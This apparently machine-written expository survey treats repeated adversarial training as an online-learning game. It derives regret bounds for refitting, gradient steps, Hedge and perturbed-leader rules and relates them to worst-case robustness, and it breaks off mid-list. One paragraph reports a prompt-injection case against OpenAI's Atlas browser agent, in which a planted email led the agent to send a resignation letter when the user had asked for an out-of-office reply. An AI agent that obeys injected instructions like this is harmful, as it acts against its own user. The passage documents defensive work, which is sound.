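# Regret guarantees for repeated adversarial training against adaptive attackers

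## The retraining loop as a repeated game

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs built to make it fail. In repeated adversarial training, this process continues after release. A defender deploys a model, an attacker finds inputs that make it fail, the defender retrains the model on those inputs and deploys it again, and the attacker then attacks the new version. Online learning, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies such sequences of decisions without assuming that the future resembles the past. Its usual measure of success is regret, the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. A regret guarantee for repeated adversarial training is a proof that the defender's regret stays small whatever attacks arrive.

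### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Research on this subject began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that people cannot distinguish from the first.

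Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the way models add up many weighted pixel values. Moving every pixel slightly in the harmful direction can change the sum a lot, because the total change grows with the number of pixels. They used this to design a one-step attack that made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked handwritten digits. When they trained a network of the same kind on ordinary and attacked digits, weighted equally, the error rate on attacked digits fell to 17.9%.

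The modern formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for a model, a for an attack, and ℓ(θ, a) for the loss, meaning the harm that the attack does to the model on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss might be the share of pictures that the model gets wrong under the attack. The worst-case loss of a model is the largest loss that any allowed attack can inflict on it:

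r(θ) = max over a of ℓ(θ, a).

Adversarial training looks for the model whose worst-case loss is smallest:

min over θ of max over a of ℓ(θ, a).

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. An "attack" can mean either a single altered input or a rule that assigns a change to each picture in a dataset. Under the second meaning, the maximum is the worst change for each picture separately. This matches the formula that Mądry and colleagues use, which averages the worst loss on each example over the data.

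The formulation is attractive because a small r(θ) means, by definition, that no allowed attack does much damage. But the defender has to fix the set of allowed attacks beforehand, for instance by letting each pixel's value change by at most some small amount, and the guarantee covers nothing outside that set. Also, nobody can solve either half of the problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues searched for the inner maximum by taking repeated small steps uphill on the loss. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best models kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Such a search can miss the worst attack, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the measured one.

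### One training run and many deployments

A single run of adversarial training already contains a loop, which *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes. At each step, an attack algorithm alters the training inputs to increase the model's loss under its current parameters, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered inputs. The loop may repeat many thousands of times before anyone outside the laboratory has access to the model. The attacker is software that the defender chose, and the failures of half-trained models harm nobody because only the finished model is released.

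*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) describes an organisation that trains its model against every attack it knows and then deploys it. A research group later publishes a new kind of attack, such as a slight spatial distortion of the image where earlier attacks changed pixel values, and the model fails against it. The organisation must quickly update a model that people are already using without losing its resistance to the older attacks, which naive retraining on the new attack tends to erode.

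One commercial example is ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI web browser with a built-in agent that can act on the user's behalf. The agent's characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent obeys them when it reads the text. OpenAI shipped a newly adversarially trained model for the agent after its automated red teaming (a program that searches for attacks) found a new class of injections. TechInformed reported that in one test, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI calls the cycle of discovery, retraining and adjusted safeguards a rapid response loop and does not expect it to end. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

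The two loops are often confused because the same mathematics applies to both. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, use online learning for what they call imaginary play, in which two algorithms play against each other inside a computer and only the solution extracted at the end matters. In repeated retraining, every intermediate model is deployed and the defender incurs real losses in every round, so the total loss over all rounds matters in itself.

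### The rules of a round

The game lasts for T rounds, numbered t = 1 to T. Each round runs in a fixed order:

1. The defender deploys a model θ_t.
2. The attacker chooses an attack a_t from the allowed set.
3. The defender suffers the loss ℓ(θ_t, a_t).
4. The defender learns which attack it was.
5. The defender retrains on what it has seen so far, which produces θ_{t+1}.

This is the standard protocol of online learning under different names. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) describes a player who commits to a decision before learning the loss that each possible decision would have incurred. Hazan also explains that the losses must be bounded, because otherwise an adversary could inflict a large loss in the first round and shrink the scale of the losses in every later round, so that the player could never recover. Here the losses are bounded because they are measured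 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Step 4 assumes that the defender has the attack a_t itself and can compute ℓ(θ, a_t) for any other model θ by replaying the attack against it. If the defender learns only that something went wrong, they know the loss of the deployed model but not the losses of the alternatives, which makes the game harder.

Step 2 does not specify what the attacker knows when it chooses. Pokutta and Xu complain, with some justice, that writers in the field use "adversary" loosely and apply results proved for one kind of attacker to another. The adversary need not even be malicious; *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that the losses might come from a fixed probability distribution. A bound that holds for every sequence of attacks covers careless attackers as well as determined ones.

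### Regret

At the end of round T the defender can look back over the recorded attacks a_1, …, a_T and ask which single model would have done best against them. That model is the comparator. The regret is the gap between the defender's total loss and the comparator's:

R_T = Σ ℓ(θ_t, a_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, a_t),

with both sums running over t = 1 to T. A no-regret rule is a retraining rule whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that R_T / T tends to zero. The name promises too much. If regret grows like the square root of T, it stands at 100 after 10,000 rounds, which is a good deal of regret in total but only 0.01 per round.

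Regret measures a defender's learning better than total loss does, because some sequences are hard for everybody. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a game in which a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, sees the true number, and incurs the squared difference as a loss. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the true number is 0 or 1. The best guess is then one half, which gives a loss of 0.25 every round, so even a player who knows all about the coin loses 250 over 1,000 rounds. Orabona proves that a player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T over T rounds, whatever the sequence. For 1,000 rounds that is about 32, so most of this player's total loss comes from the coin rather than from how well the player learned.

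A retraining game small enough to work through by hand has two models, A and B, and two attacks, blurring and rotation. Blurring causes a loss of 0.90 for model A and 0.80 for model B. Rotation causes a loss of 0.80 for model A and 0.95 for model B. The defender starts with A and in each later round deploys whichever model has the lower total loss on the attacks recorded so far. The attacker always picks the attack that causes the higher loss for the deployed model.

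| Round | Deployed model | Attack | Defender's loss | Loss of A on this attack | Loss of B on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | blurring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | rotation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | A | blurring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | B | rotation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total | | | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.50 |

Model B has the lower cumulative loss after round 1 (0.80 against 0.90), model A after round 2 (1.70 against 1.75), and model B again after round 3 (2.55 against 2.60). The defender's total loss is 3.70, and that of the comparator, model A, is 3.40. The regret is therefore 0.30, or 0.075 per round, while the defender's average loss is 0.925 out of a possible 1. The defender did respectably by the standard of regret even though almost every attack succeeded, because regret compares it only with the two models it could choose from, and both were bad.

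A defender can also have low losses and high regret. If it deploys a model that loses 0.25 in each of the four rounds, when another available model would have lost nothing, its total loss is 1.00, the comparator's is 0, and its regret is 1.00. That is more than three times the regret in the table, with about a quarter of the total loss.

The comparator's loss of 3.40 in the table is calculated on the recorded attacks, including two rotations that the attacker chose because B was deployed. If the defender had kept A throughout, the attacker would have blurred every time and A would have lost 3.60. Policy regret is a different measure that accounts for this reaction, which ordinary regret ignores.

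Dai and colleagues use absolute limits rather than a relative measure. They limit the loss against the worst attack known at the time, with a looser limit during a grace period after each discovery and a stricter one afterward. The defender in the table would fail any sensible limit of this kind. But there may be no model the defender could train that meets such a limit, in which case failing it doesn't show how well the defender retrains.

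### Convexity

Most regret proofs depend on the shape of the loss as the model varies, and the shape they want is convex. Picture the loss as the height of a surface above the space of all models, with one attack held fixed. The surface is convex if it looks like a bowl: stretch a string between any two points on it, and the string never passes below the surface. In symbols, for any two models θ and θ′ and any λ between 0 and 1,

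ℓ((1 − λ)θ + λθ′, a) ≤ (1 − λ) ℓ(θ, a) + λ ℓ(θ′, a).

The set of models must also be convex, so that every blend of two models on the left-hand side is itself a model the defender may deploy. The proofs use the fact that a plane tangent to a smooth convex loss lies on or below the loss everywhere. The slope at the deployed model therefore limits how much better any other model could be, including the comparator, which nobody can identify until the last round is over. There is no such limit when the loss has several separate valleys, because the slope in one doesn't indicate the depth of another. The attacker's maximisation preserves convexity. Orabona lists among the basic facts that the maximum of several convex functions is convex, so if every attack gives a convex loss, the worst-case loss r(θ) is convex too. The loss of a neural network is in general not convex in its parameters, as Mądry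 and colleagues acknowledge for their own training problem.

### Two questions

Low regret alone does not imply robustness. A defender cares about r(θ_t), the greatest loss that any allowed attack could cause the currently deployed model. Regret measures only the losses from attacks that actually arrived, relative to a comparator that may itself be weak. Connecting the two quantities requires further facts about the attacker and the available models.

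A defender cannot always achieve low regret. In a two-option example from Hazan, the player chooses A or B in each round by a deterministic rule, so an adversary who knows the rule can make every choice wrong. Over T rounds the player makes T mistakes, while the better of always choosing A and always choosing B makes at most T/2. The regret is therefore at least T/2, or one half per round. Randomizing the choice avoids this problem, provided that the adversary cannot see the current draw before it acts. Convexity can also help, because it lets the defender deploy a blend of the two options instead of choosing one.

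## Retraining rules and the regret of each

In step 5 of each round, the defender retrains on the attacks it has seen, but the game does not specify how. On one simple sequence of attacks, worked through below, a defender that refits to all past attacks incurs about 1 unit more loss per round than it would have with a single model kept throughout. If it takes small gradient steps instead, the excess is about 0.01 per round.

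### Refitting to the record

The crudest rule is to fit the latest attack and forget the rest:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ(θ, a_t).

Retraining on only the latest attack can fail even when the losses are well behaved. In Orabona's guessing game, if the true numbers alternate between 0 and 1, a player who repeats the last number loses 1 in every round after the first. A player who always guesses one half loses only 0.25 per round, so the first player's regret stays at about 0.75 per round. Dai and colleagues warn of a milder form of the same problem, in which a retrained model loses resistance to older attacks.

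The natural remedy is to refit to every attack so far, a rule known as follow the leader:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ(θ, a_1) + … + ℓ(θ, a_t).

In the guessing game this means guessing the average of the past numbers, which is the strategy with regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T. To see why it works there, imagine a defender who could retrain one round early and meet attack a_t with θ_{t+1}, a model already fitted to a_t. This imaginary defender never has positive regret:

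Σ ℓ(θ_{t+1}, a_t) ≤ min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, a_t).

Orabona credits the result to James Hannan in 1957. The proof is by induction. With one round, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the inequality holds for the first T − 1 rounds, the imaginary defender's loss over those rounds is at most that of any fixed model, including θ_{T+1}. Adding ℓ(θ_{T+1}, a_T) to both sides makes the right side the total loss of θ_{T+1}, which is by definition the best model for all T attacks.

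The real defender is one retraining behind the imaginary one, so its regret is at most the sum of the gaps between them:

R_T ≤ Σ [ℓ(θ_t, a_t) − ℓ(θ_{t+1}, a_t)].

Each term measures how much one retraining improves the model on the newest attack. Small terms mean low regret, so a large improvement on the latest attack may not be a sign of progress. In the guessing game, one new number shifts an average of t numbers by at most about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds grows only like ln T.

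The rule doesn't guarantee that the terms stay small. Suppose the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is g_t θ, where the number g_t describes the attack. The attacker plays g_1 = 0.5 and then alternates between −1 and +1, so the losses lie between −1 and 1. A fixed θ has a total loss of θ times the sum of the g's, so the best fit is −1 when the sum is positive and +1 when it is negative.

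| Round | Deployed θ_t | Attack g_t | Defender's loss | Sum of g's after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The defender loses 1 in every round after the first, while the model θ = 0 loses nothing. If the loss is rescaled to (1 + g_t θ)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, the defender loses 1 in each of these rounds and θ = 0 loses one half. The sequence is fixed in advance, so the attacker doesn't have to watch the defender.

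These losses are linear and therefore convex, so convexity alone does not guarantee low regret for follow the leader. *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (2017) explains that the linear case is fundamental because replacing a convex loss with its tangent at the deployed model can only increase the regret. A rule that has low regret on every sequence of linear losses, including sequences chosen in response to the defender, therefore has low regret on convex losses too.

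What refitting needs is curvature. A loss is α-strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere at least as fast as the parabola (α/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. Suppose also that moving the model by one unit never changes the loss by more than L. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) gives a simple proof that follow the leader then has regret of at most

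(2L²/α)(1 + ln T).

After t attacks the total loss has curvature of at least αt, so adding one new loss with slope at most L moves the minimum by at most 2L/(αt). This changes the loss on the newest attack by at most 2L²/(αt), and summing over rounds gives a regret bound that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters makes any convex loss strongly convex, but the bound then applies to the penalised loss, and a smaller penalty gives a smaller α and therefore a larger bound.

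### A thirteen-round cycle

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example of the same failure. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker observes those probabilities before striking. Security planners have used such models to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The paper's example has two targets, and the attacker strikes one or both in each round. The defender knows how often each kind of attack has occurred and plays the best strategy for those frequencies, which is follow the leader with payoffs in place of losses.

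Only two strategies matter. Strategy A always guards target 2 and earns −1/4 against a single strike and 3/4 against a double strike. Strategy B guards target 1 a third of the time and target 2 otherwise, and earns 7/12 against a single strike and 1/2 against a double strike. Strategy A earns more against the recorded attacks when the ratio of double to single strikes is above 10 to 3, and B earns more when it is below.

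The attacker repeats a cycle of 13 rounds, striking once in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and twice in all the others. Whenever the record shifts to favour A, the attacker strikes once. The record then favours B for the next three rounds, and the attacker strikes twice in each. From round 2 to round 13, the defender therefore always holds the worse of the two strategies against the attack. Keeping either A or B for the whole cycle would earn 6.75, while the defender earns at most 4.50. Its regret is at least 2.25 per cycle, a third of what it could have earned by keeping one strategy.

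### When the attacker refits too

Follow the leader does much better against an opponent who also uses it. In each round, the defender deploys the model that would have done best against all past attacks, and the attacker picks the attack that would have done the most damage to all past models. George Brown proposed this arrangement, called fictitious play, as a way to solve games.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every finite game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In the notation used here, she showed that

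max over a of (1/T) Σ ℓ(θ_t, a) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ ℓ(θ, a_t)

tends to zero. The maximum is the average damage of the best fixed attack against the models deployed so far, and the minimum is the average loss of the best fixed model against the attacks so far. Both approach the minimax value for mixtures, the lowest expected loss that a defender can guarantee by choosing its model at random. In the game with models A and B and the attacks blurring and rotation, that value is 0.86. The defender ends up deploying model A in 60% of rounds, and the attacker ends up blurring in 60% of them.

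Robinson's theorem also implies that both sides' regret per round goes to zero. The difference above, multiplied by T, equals the defender's regret plus the attacker's regret (the total damage of the best fixed attack minus the damage actually done). Follow the leader never has negative regret, because the loss in each round is at least the increase in the lowest total loss of any fixed model. Since neither regret is negative and their sum grows more slowly than T, each must also grow more slowly than T.

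The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes a limit without giving a bound for a particular number of rounds, and it assumes an attacker who targets the whole history of models. If the attacker instead always picks the worst attack on the currently deployed model, as in the table of blurring and rotation, the refitting defender's average loss approaches 0.92 in the long run. The better fixed model averages 0.86 against the same attacks, so the regret settles at 0.06 per round.

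### Refitting until no new attack appears

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, gave an early formal treatment of retraining on accumulated attacks. They studied classifiers that separate malicious items, such as spam, from harmless ones. Their procedure, RAD, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each malicious item, compute the altered version that an attacker would use to evade this classifier.
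3. Add every altered version that is not already in the data.
4. Repeat until there is nothing new to add.

If only finitely many altered versions are possible, the loop must stop, and in the experiments it usually did so after 5 to 20 repetitions. The guarantee applies once the loop stops, because every evasion of the final classifier is then already in the training data. The final training loss therefore includes the loss from each evasion, so it is at least as large as the classifier's loss under attack on the same items. That loss is at least as large as the lowest loss under attack that any classifier could achieve. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as minimising an upper bound on that optimum.

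The upper bound can be far from the optimum. In the straight-line example, on the scale from 0 to 1, suppose the data starts with the single item g = 0.5, which the attacker can change to −1 or +1. The best fit is θ = −1, and the attacker responds with g = −1. The next fit is θ = +1, and the attacker responds with g = +1. The third fit is θ = −1 again, and the loop stops because the worst attack on it is already in the data. The final training loss is 1.25. The guarantee holds throughout, but the final model's worst-case loss is 1, the highest possible, while the model θ = 0 has a worst-case loss of 0.5.

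Li and colleagues also require that the defender never remove or reweight an attack once it has been added, and that the evasions be as good as a real attacker's, although finding the best evasion is computationally intractable for many models. For a search that may miss the best evasion, they prove a version of their result that holds with high probability and has an extra error term. These results are not regret bounds, because the loop runs before deployment and only the last classifier matters.

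Retraining performed considerably better in experiments than the guarantee requires. Li and colleagues simulated attacks on Enron emails, described by 2,000 word frequencies, and on handwritten digits, using three kinds of classifier, including a neural network. Accuracy after retraining hardly depended on how easily the attacker could alter an item, and accuracy on unaltered items was never significantly worse than without retraining. An earlier method that tackled the minimisation directly could handle only 10 to 30 features. On a 30-feature version of the email data, retraining did nearly as well as that method and ran much faster. Li and colleagues also tested the filter on emails that human volunteers had rewritten to get past a spam filter, and the volunteers were much weaker than the simulated attacker.

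### Taking small steps

A defender can avoid the wild swings of follow the leader by moving the model only a little after each attack. Martin Zinkevich introduced this rule, online gradient descent, in 2003:

θ_{t+1} = Π(θ_t − η ∇ℓ(θ_t, a_t)).

The gradient ∇ℓ(θ_t, a_t) points in the direction in which the loss on the latest attack rises fastest, and the step size η sets how far the model moves the opposite way. If the step leaves the set of allowed models, Π returns the nearest allowed one. Let D be the greatest distance between two allowed models and G the greatest length of any gradient. For convex losses, the step size η = D/(G√T) guarantees

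R_T ≤ GD√T.

The proof, as Orabona sets it out, follows the distance between the deployed model and the comparator u. One step changes the squared distance as follows:

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η[ℓ(θ_t, a_t) − ℓ(u, a_t)] + η²G².

When the deployed model does much worse than the comparator, the middle term is large and the step brings the two closer together. That cannot go on for long, because the squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero. Summing over all rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

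R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

A smaller η increases the first term and a larger η increases the second. The step size above makes them equal.

In the straight-line example D = 2 and G = 1, so for 10,000 rounds the step size is 0.02 and the bound is 200. The deployed model alternates between −0.01 and +0.01, and the defender loses about 100 in total, compared with 9,999 under follow the leader. A defender who prefers full refits can get the same effect by adding a single fixed penalty of θ²/(2η) to the total loss. Researchers call this rule follow the regularised leader, and in this example it produces exactly the same models.

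Online gradient descent needs only one gradient per attack and no archive of old attacks. But with this step size, its guarantee is weaker than refitting's when the losses are curved. In the guessing game, its regret bound is of order √T, whereas refitting achieves ln T. When losses lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds (GD)², which is 10,000 rounds when GD = 100.

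### Reweighting a fixed set of models

Hedge requires neither gradients nor convexity. The defender prepares N models in advance and gives each a weight of 1. In every round it draws one model at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and deploys it. It then replays the round's attack against all N models and multiplies the weight of each model θ_i by exp(−η ℓ(θ_i, a_t)), so models with high losses become less likely to be drawn. If the attacker doesn't know the current draw, the expected regret against the best of the N models is at most √(T ln N / 2).

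For the proof, let W_t be the sum of the weights at the start of round t, so that W_1 = N. Let H be the defender's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best model.

1. The best model ends with weight exp(−ηL*), so W_{T+1} ≥ exp(−ηL*).
2. In round t the sum of the weights changes by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η ℓ(θ_i, a_t)) under the defender's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, limits this factor to exp(−ηh_t + η²/8), where h_t is the defender's expected loss in that round.
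3. Multiplying the factors for all rounds gives W_{T+1} ≤ N exp(−ηH + Tη²/8).
4. Combining steps 1 and 3 and taking logarithms gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
5. With η = √(8 ln N / T), each of the two terms equals √(T ln N / 8), and their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

For 1,000 models and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or 1.9% of the maximum loss per round. Adding models has little effect, since a million of them would raise the bound only to about 263. The number of rounds matters much more. With 1,000 models, the bound after 100 rounds is 18.6, or nearly 19% per round, and a defender that updates once a day needs 27 years to reach 10,000 rounds. Hedge also creates no new models, so if every one of the N models is weak against some attack, the defender can only randomize among weak models.

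In general, no retraining rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than order √T. Chen and colleagues prove this for their security game using attacks that depend on coin tosses. Nobody can predict the tosses, so on average no defender gains by adapting. In hindsight, though, one of two fixed strategies will have done better than the other by chance, by an amount of order √T, and that advantage counts as the defender's regret.

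### Refitting with noise

Replaying every attack against every model becomes impossible when the set of models is enormous. Follow the perturbed leader avoids this by keeping the full refit and adding random noise to it:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ(θ, a_1) + … + ℓ(θ, a_t) − ⟨σ, θ⟩.

Here σ is a fresh random vector in each round, and ⟨σ, θ⟩ is its dot product with θ. Hannan introduced the idea, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed it in 2005. In *Online Non-Convex Learning*, Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) draw each entry of σ from an exponential distribution. They note that more noise makes successive models more alike but makes each one fit the record less well.

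The straight-line example shows the stabilising effect. Let σ be exponential with a mean of 100. The sum of the g's is always 0.5 or −0.5, so the noise almost always outweighs it, and the defender deploys θ = +1 in nearly every round, losing 1 and gaining 1 alternately. It switches to −1 only when the sum is 0.5 and the noise is below 0.5, and the noise is that small with a probability of about 0.5%. The expected loss is about 0.005 per round, or 50 over 10,000 rounds.

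Chen and colleagues fix their security defender in the same way, by adding noise to its tally of past attacks before it computes the best strategy. They prove an expected regret of at most 4CF√(K(F + 1)T), where C is the largest number of attackers in a round, F the largest number of targets that one attacker can strike, and K the number of attacker types. For the game with the 13-round cycle (C = 1, F = 2, K = 1), this is about 13.9√T. Plain refitting has a regret of at least 0.17 per round, so the noisy rule is provably better only after about 6,400 rounds. In a simulation of that cycle, an older method that settles permanently on strategy B beat the noisy rule. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how they built the sequence.

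The guarantees for Hedge and the perturbed leader hold only if the attacker does not see the current random draw. Online gradient descent does not need this condition because, as Pokutta and Xu point out, it makes no random draw. The perturbed leader also needs an optimisation oracle, an assumed procedure that finds a global minimum, or nearly one, of any training loss given to it. With such an oracle, Suggala and Netrapalli extend the √T bound to nonconvex losses.

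## What low average regret says about robustness

Several of the retraining rules above drive regret per round towards zero whatever attacks arrive. Regret is computed from the recorded losses, whereas robustness depends on the worst-case loss r(θ). If the attacker finds the most damaging attack in every round, these losses are the same, and a bound on regret also bounds robustness.

### From regret to worst-case loss

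A best-responding attacker always plays the most damaging allowed attack on the currently deployed model. Let θ* be the model with the smallest worst-case loss. The argument has five steps.

1. The attacker always does as much damage as possible, so Σ ℓ(θ_t, a_t) = Σ r(θ_t).
2. By the definition of regret, Σ r(θ_t) = min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, a_t) + R_T.
3. The comparator does at least as well on the recorded attacks as θ* does, so the minimum in step 2 is at most Σ ℓ(θ*, a_t).
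4. No attack costs θ* more than r(θ*), so Σ ℓ(θ*, a_t) ≤ T r(θ*).
5. Dividing by T gives

(1/T) Σ r(θ_t) ≤ min over θ of r(θ) + R_T / T.

On average, the deployed models are therefore nearly as robust as the most robust model available. The derivation doesn't use convexity or gradients, so the inequality holds for neural networks as well as linear models. The retraining rule affects the bound only through R_T.

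In the four-round game with blurring and rotation, the average worst-case loss was 0.925. Model A has the smaller worst-case loss, 0.90, and the regret was 0.075 per round, so the bound is 0.90 + 0.075 = 0.975. The slack of 0.05 comes from step 4, because the attacker rotated in half of the rounds and model A's loss under rotation is only 0.80.

Convexity still matters, because without it low regret may be impossible against this attacker. In the same game, every deployed model loses at least 0.90. But for any sequence of attacks, either A or B has an average loss of at most 0.86, because 0.86 is the minimax value for mixtures. Regret is therefore at least 0.04 per round under any rule, which is the gap between the best single model and the best mixture. The gap disappears when the losses and the set of models are convex, because averaging the models in a mixture gives a single model that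 does at least as well as the mixture against every attack.

Randomising also closes the gap, provided that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not the current draw. If r(p) is the largest expected loss that any attack can cause against a mixture p, the five steps still hold with the best mixture in place of θ*, and the average of r(p_t) is at most the minimax value for mixtures plus R_T / T. With Hedge, two models and 10,000 rounds, R_T / T is at most about 0.006, so the average worst-case expected loss in the blurring game is at most 0.866.

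### Which model the bound covers

The inequality bounds an average over T models, but a defender who stops after round T usually wants to keep only one. At least one of the T models must have a worst-case loss no higher than the average. If the attacker always best-responds, the defender can find such a model by choosing the round with the lowest recorded loss. This no longer works if the attacker sometimes misses its best attack, because a low loss may only reflect a weak attack.

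A defender can also pick one of the T rounds at random and keep its model, whose expected worst-case loss is the average over the T models. When that average is close to the minimum, the chosen model is unlikely to be far above the minimum, because no model has a worst-case loss below it to offset a very high one. If the average exceeds the minimum by 0.01, at most 10% of the models can exceed the minimum by 0.10 or more, and at most 2% by 0.50 or more.

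Keeping all T models and drawing a fresh one for each query is safer still. The attacker must then choose a single attack against the whole collection, and the largest average loss is never more than the average of the largest losses:

max over a of (1/T) Σ ℓ(θ_t, a) ≤ (1/T) Σ r(θ_t).

In the blurring game, drawing A and B equally often has a worst-case expected loss of 0.875, compared with the average of 0.925. The defender has to store and serve every model to do this, and loses the benefit if the attacker can see the draw.

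If the loss is convex in the model parameters, the defender can average the parameters of the deployed models and keep only the averaged model. The worst-case loss is then also convex, so the averaged model's worst-case loss is at most the average of the deployed models' worst-case losses. In the straight-line example, the follow-the-leader defender deployed θ = 0, −1, +1 and −1 in the first four rounds. On the scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case losses of these models are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.875. The averaged model is θ = −0.25, with a worst-case loss of 0.625. Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks has no such guarantee.

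### The last model

Most defenders would keep the model they deployed last, but the inequality does not bound that model's worst-case loss. Even with a total regret of 186 over 10,000 rounds, the final model could have a worst-case loss of 1.

Play need not settle down even when both sides use sensible rules with low average regret, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. They studied zero-sum games in which both sides follow the regularised leader, a family of rules that includes Hedge. They treated time as continuous, so that each side adjusts its probabilities smoothly. Each side's regret per unit of time then falls as fast as a constant divided by t, faster than the 1/√t of the round-by-round game. But if some equilibrium uses every option with positive probability, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close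 to its starting point infinitely often.

The blurring game has such an equilibrium, with A deployed 60% of the time and blurring used 60% of the time. When the defender deploys A more often than that, the attacker shifts to blurring. B then becomes the better choice, so the defender shifts to B, the attacker responds with rotation, and the defender returns to A. Both time-averaged probabilities approach 60%, while the current probabilities keep cycling. For almost every starting point at which the defender deploys A 95% of the time, the defender keeps returning to nearly that mixture, whose worst-case expected loss is 0.895 rather than 0.86.

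The proof rests on two facts about the running differences in payoff between the options. Any region of starting points changes shape over time but keeps its volume, so the paths cannot all shrink onto one point. A certain quantity also stays constant along each path, which stops the path from going off to infinity. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that motion with both properties keeps returning to where it began. However, the rule does converge when the game has only one equilibrium and neither side randomises in it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that in intermediate cases, players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest.

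Researchers have since found rules whose last strategy does converge. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), optimistic gradient descent and the extra-gradient method both converge this way in zero-sum games, while several variants of Hedge do not. Optimistic gradient descent uses the latest gradient to predict the next one and steps according to that prediction. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it for the real step. Both reduce the circling by reacting to where the opponent is heading. The best possible speed of convergence is still unknown, even for games with linear payoffs.

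The speed of convergence depends heavily on what each side observes. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures convergence by the duality gap, the most damage any attack could do to the defender's current mixture minus the least damage any model could suffer from the attacker's current mixture. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on the size of the game.

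| What the players see after each round | Best rate for the last strategy | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient of their expected loss | 1/t achievable | 100 |
| Their own loss and the opponent's action | 1/t^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Only their own loss, result in expectation | 1/t^(1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Only their own loss, result with high probability | 1/t^(1/4) | 100,000,000 |

The retraining game, where the defender learns which attack arrived, resembles the setting in the second row. Hait and colleagues proved the rate in that row, and one of their motivating examples is a defender who sees which targets an attacker probed. Their algorithm also changes its strategy only about log t times in t rounds, which would suit a defender for whom retraining is expensive. They explain that when players must explore, the last strategy is harder to control than regret, because low regret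 requires good play only in most rounds, while last-iterate convergence requires it in every round.

These results help a defender less than they seem to, because the duality gap can vanish only if the attacker's strategy also approaches equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), for example, has each player use the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning rule would have chosen, so the last strategy played is the average. The players can reconstruct the feedback that rule needs only if payoffs are linear and everyone uses the same method, and a real attacker has no reason to use it.

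### Training on a reweighted mix of losses

A defender who knows the possible attacks in advance can use the same mathematics to build a robust mixture before deployment. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, did this for a list of m loss functions, such as the errors a digit classifier makes under m kinds of distortion. They swapped the usual roles, so that the attacker follows a no-regret rule and the defender simply responds. Each repetition has two steps:

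1. The attacker gives each of the m losses a weight proportional to exp(η × the total of that loss so far), so losses that have hurt the defender gain weight.
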